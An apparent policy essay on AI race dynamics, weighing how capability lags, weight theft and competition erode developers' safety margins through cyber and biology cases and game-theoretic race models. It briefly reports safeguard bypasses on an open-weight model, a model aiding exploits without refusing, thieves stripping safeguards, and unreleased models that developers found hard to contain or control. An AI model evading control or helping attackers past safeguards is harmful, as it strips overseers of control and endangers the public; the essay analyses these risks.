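Mythos Preview may also have been a bigger advance for attack than for defence. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Defenders most need the ability to find flaws, although a working exploit can help them decide which to repair first.

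The head start lasted about five months. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had arrived. They pointed to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

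Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give a similar interval for a later pair of models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's on three simulated networks with stronger defences than before, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic had released its model in June, and Moonshot published the weights of its own in November, five months later. That gap fits fairly well with AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, which the institute had warned in July might not hold for the recent jump in hacking ability.

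For ordinary criminals, the lag may be even shorter than these comparisons suggest. CAISI tested closed American models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have safeguards on. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one that refuses.

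Defenders using AI had much less time in October 2026. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to check PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and found two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

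By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026) reported no mass attacks. This is encouraging, since defenders found the flaws first and some large sites protected themselves while the fixes spread. But five days is too short to call it a success, because WannaCry came almost two months after Microsoft's fix. The case also suggests that AI may leave defenders only days to respond once a flaw is known, even if they have months to prepare for a new model.

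### Biology in 2026

The evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons is weaker than the evidence on hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Practical work may depend on skills that written advice doesn't teach, much as Soviet engineers could not learn chipmaking from a finished chip.

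The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and it provides little evidence about people who already have training. It tested models from mid-2025, and at 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the frontier has since advanced by about 20 points.

Developers' own assessments are more cautious. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this ability had already begun. Anthropic has one risk threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel types. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold.

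These ratings are compatible with the trial because a developer may apply strict safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, while a trial tests for a measurable effect on ordinary people. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's judgement on the higher threshold but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

A late warning would be especially harmful in biology because the defences take so long to build. Software companies can release a fix within days, but new vaccines need trials and factories, and a network for detecting outbreaks needs trained staff in many places. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would make an attack harder even for someone who already had the knowledge. Governments can start on these measures without waiting for a better AI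 model, and a developer's lead of five months would be too short to complete most of them.

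## What outpacing does to safety margins

A five-month lead may be long enough to test a new model before anyone uses it, though it is too short to build vaccine factories. The argument for outpacing relies on there being enough time to test, because its last premise is that the leader can go faster without giving up necessary care. How careful the leader can be depends on its safety margin, which is the time and effort it has to test, correct or hold back a system before competition forces its use.

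### A lead as time to be careful

Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because it gives developers time to be careful. In *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a lead of one to two years would give American developers a reasonable chance to make a very powerful system safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave no margin for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his suggestion that the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead by doing extra work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend.

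He used this point against people who thought leaks wouldn't matter as long as American developers moved fast enough. He replied that even if the United States stayed just ahead, it would have lost the time it needed for safety.

Dario Amodei also wants both speed and care. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wrote in a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that there is no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" in the critical period. He therefore expects to gain some of the time for caution from export controls, as Aschenbrenner does from better security.

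A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. A company could use its lead to win customers instead.

### How long the leader can pause

Suppose a spy passes on everything the leader develops, and the rival needs six months in total to obtain and apply each advance. If the leader stops development to test its newest system, the rival keeps receiving the advances of the previous six months. It draws level when they run out, so:

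longest pause = total delay − months of lead the leader wants to keep

A leader that wants to keep two months of its lead can pause for four months, no matter how fast it was advancing before. If it had been advancing twice as fast, it would start the pause with twice the capability lead, but the rival would also close the gap twice as fast, because the stolen advances it had yet to receive would be twice as large.

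A leader that pauses eventually regains its full lead over a rival that only copies, so it could pause repeatedly. At a pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a three-month pause cuts the leader's capability lead from 7 points to 3.5. Six months after work resumes, the lead is back to 7 points, because by then the rival has also gone three months with nothing new to copy.

A pause sets the leader back much further if the rival does its own research. If the rival advances at 12 points a year without stealing anything, it gains 3 points during a three-month pause. A leader advancing at 14 points a year then needs 18 months to win them back. Chinese developers do much of their own research and trail by about four to eight months on most measures, so American developers could probably pause for a few weeks and keep their lead, but not for half a year. A leader whose newest model has just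 been stolen has no lead, so any pause puts it behind.

Faster progress also gives the testers more to do. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. In a three-month test period, that length grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. If progress became twice as fast, it would grow by a factor of 3.2. After the same three months of testing, the company's next model would then differ much more from the one the testers had examined.

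Testing also doesn't restrain a thief. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and plans to test it until 1 April. A thief who copies the weights on the first day and needs two months to get them running can start using the model on 1 March. The thief can remove its safeguards and won't know about any faults the testers find later that month. Aschenbrenner worried about terrorists doing this, and about a rival state skipping every precaution in its hurry. The longer a developer holds back a model for safety, the more it needs security that can keep the model from people who won't wait.

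### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the care developers take. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

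A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own level to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to try if the second figure is at least as large, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is:

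s = Δ / e (but never more than 1)

At an enmity of 1, a leader with a gap of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If theft halves the gap, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. The risk rises even if the thief misuses nothing, because the leader itself becomes less careful.

A leader has room for more care only if its lead grows in months. Working faster widens its capability gap, which seems to favour outpacing, but precautions take time, and when everyone works faster, each month a team saves by skipping them yields more capability. If complete safety takes a year and the leader is six months ahead, the gap is 0.5 on the model's scale at any speed.

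Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

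A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it would probably lose otherwise, and a team that knows its rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low, two teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than two that know only their own.

A rival with a spy learns how far ahead the leader is and gets closer by using what it has stolen. Theft can also bring in new competitors. With an enmity of 1 and full information, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 75 per cent.

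*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a similar trade-off between safety and performance for states with a dangerous new military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close have more reason to neglect safety. Theft both reveals the gap between rivals and narrows it, so it makes them more likely to discover that they are close.

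The leader may also not know about the theft. It might then test a system for months, believing nobody else is close, while a rival prepares to use a copy. If it suspects a theft but can't confirm one, it may rush even if its secrets are safe.

Theft doesn't always make a race worse, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind leads people to take risks, so a rival that catches up by stealing might become more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states use technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that this depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the follower is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so theft adds to the danger. Between bitter rivals who are already close in capability,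 catching up can lower the risk they share.

### What competition does to the pace

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how fast companies would go if they could agree on a pace. His model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but lowers a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

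| Situation in the model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, which may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

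These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he leaves out foreign competition and the benefits of AI to customers. The comparison between the rows is more useful than any one figure. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest comes from each company counting only its own share of the danger it creates.

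Gan also finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. If every company instantly stole every other company's discoveries, the effect should be much the same. But even a short delay gives the discoverer a head start, which restores some of the reason to race. Theft also usually goes one way. A rival that steals everything and publishes nothing has the leader's discoveries as well as its own, so it can still win.

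### Whether speed can buy safety in other ways

An advocate of outpacing can reply that safety research depends on better AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two versions of this argument before rejecting the race. Researchers need powerful systems to study, since findings about weak ones may not hold for strong ones. Powerful systems could also do safety research themselves, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned. If AI made safety researchers five times as productive, the leader could do as much testing in a three-month pause as it could in 15 months without AI's help.

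This is the best reply to the limit on pausing, and it is probably right about some work, such as running large numbers of routine tests. It is less convincing for work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. METR got nothing useful from the models it tried for that task. The reply also depends on companies giving safety the resources they promised. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team meant to build an automated safety researcher, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the team never received the fifth of the company's computing power it had been promised.

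Competition can also reduce the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model, safety research that works 25 per cent better would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept the same pace. But the companies respond by racing faster, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent.

A second reply is that a wide lead calms a race because the follower gives up hope of winning. Both of the older models support this, but Stafford and Trager (2022) find that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In their model, the leader shares some of its other discoveries, and in return the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The follower has to be close enough to threaten to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. A follower that can steal the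 discoveries anyway has less reason to accept such a bargain, so the leader would need to protect whatever it hoped to trade.

The third reply is that a leader who stops alone just hands the lead to someone else. This is largely true when the rival can do its own research. If one company in Gan's model adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the world gets much less safety than if the same rule applied to everyone. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't easily see whether a rival has stopped, each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

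But this is a reason against stopping alone for a long time. It doesn't show that the leader would lose its position by testing for a few weeks, or secure it by skipping safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that if rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up safety rules to go faster loses the rules for good and keeps the advantage only briefly. He cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Even if the lag in months is longer than such percentages suggest, it is short enough for his argument.

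### What developers do under pressure

Until recently, role-playing games were one of the few ways to watch people make such choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which players run governments and AI companies. The theft of model weights or secret methods was one of the most common events. Companies often told governments that safety mattered to them but gave it low priority internally. Several teams tended to reach the most powerful AI at about the same time. This is modest evidence about how real companies behave, because players don't risk their own money or lives and the account relies on the memories of three organisers.

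In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web mentions in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Critics cited the decision as proof that the company had joined the race it warned about. The decision also fits the models, in which a promise to slow down alone hurts a company a lot and achieves little. Gan cites Amodei among those who object that a company may lose its commercial lead if it slows its research. Objecting to slowing down alone is consistent with wanting everyone to slow down, and in September Amodei published an essay called *We must pace the frontier*, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists in its references.

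METR examined Anthropic's caution more directly in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw material that the public version left out, which led it to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

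The premise that the leader can go faster and still be careful enough has a serious problem. If models are safe mostly because of what they can't yet do, every advance removes some of that safety, and faster progress leaves less time to replace it.

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that in November many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

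The report, which relies on insiders, is partly encouraging because companies that hold back profitable products are still exercising some care. Anthropic had already held back Claude Mythos Preview in April. But a model that a company considers too dangerous to release is also one of the most valuable things a spy could steal from it. Holding the model back increases the safety margin only if the company can prevent its theft.

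On 29 September Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model the audits can make development safer, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster. If the three companies in the model had to devote a quarter of their compute to safety instead of a twentieth, they would race harder, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

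### Joint restraint

If both sides stop, the leader can pause for longer than the rival's total delay without falling behind. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, therefore argue that the United States and China should agree not to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. Like people who favour a race, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They conclude from this that a race could lead to war, loss of control over the system, or a dangerous concentration of power at home.

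Theft is part of their argument about war. If spies can steal an American project's results, China keeps pace and the project defeats its own purpose. If they can't, China may see an attack on American data centres as its only way to avoid defeat. They therefore think good security doesn't make a race safe, because preventing theft raises the risk of attack.

The second half of this dilemma is weaker. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless, at least until clear signs emerge that AI is rapidly improving itself. Theft also needn't defeat a project completely, since a rival six months behind might be too late if the advantage is decisive. But the first half is a strong objection to relying on speed alone, because a faster project gives a successful spy more to take.

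Whether states can agree to stop depends on what they would gain by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs on the left below to illustrate the view of those who favour a race. Katzke and Futerman use the payoffs on the right.

| | As advocates of a race see it | According to Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
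| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

On the left, racing is better whatever the rival does, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. On the right, racing is better only if the rival races too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state should hold back as well when:

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, so even a fairly distrustful state would hold back. The result depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would hold back only if it thought the rival more likely than not to do the same.

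Theft can turn the situation on the left into the one on the right. A state that races alone gains less if its rival can steal the results. If theft lowers that payoff from 4 to 2.5, holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back. But theft also benefits the state that doesn't race. A state that expects to steal whatever its rival builds may prefer a race to an agreement under which neither builds anything worth stealing.

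Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state races despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. It will change its mind only if evidence about China's activities brings the second figure below 10 per cent.

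Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide such evidence, because training a superintelligence would take huge data centres that satellites can see. But states often reject arms control when inspectors would learn too much, and a country worried about the theft of its AI models has good reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres. They suggest keeping the largest training centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. This would protect military secrets, but the training centres would still contain the methods a spy most wants.

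Inspections may also get harder with time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which satellites couldn't find. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down.

Theorists disagree about whether self-interest is enough to bring states to an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and looks for conditions under which countries would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. It varies, among other things, how much the winner gains over the loser. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players continue however large the catastrophe would be, because each is so afraid of coming second.

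*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) explains why rules might be necessary even when everyone would be better off being careful. For a short race, it compares developers who follow safety procedures with others who ignore them and work s times as fast, but risk a disaster with probability p. Careful development is better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s, but developers choose it on their own only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, a mandatory safety rule improves the outcome, while below 33 per cent it does harm by holding back useful progress. Careful developers do better when the final prize is far away, so a theft that saves a rival most of the work makes carelessness more attractive by bringing the prize closer.

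It is also unclear whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is, and they warn that American talk of a race could start one. They favour joint safety research, which might succeed even if broader agreements fail. However, governments would have to act much faster than usual. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

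Even a successful agreement to pause would not remove the need for security. If secrets kept leaking during the pause, a rival that gets the leader's advances six months late would have all of them after six months. If the rival then broke the agreement, the leader would fall behind unless it noticed at once. If the leader had instead kept its six-month lead, it would have several months to discover the cheating and respond.
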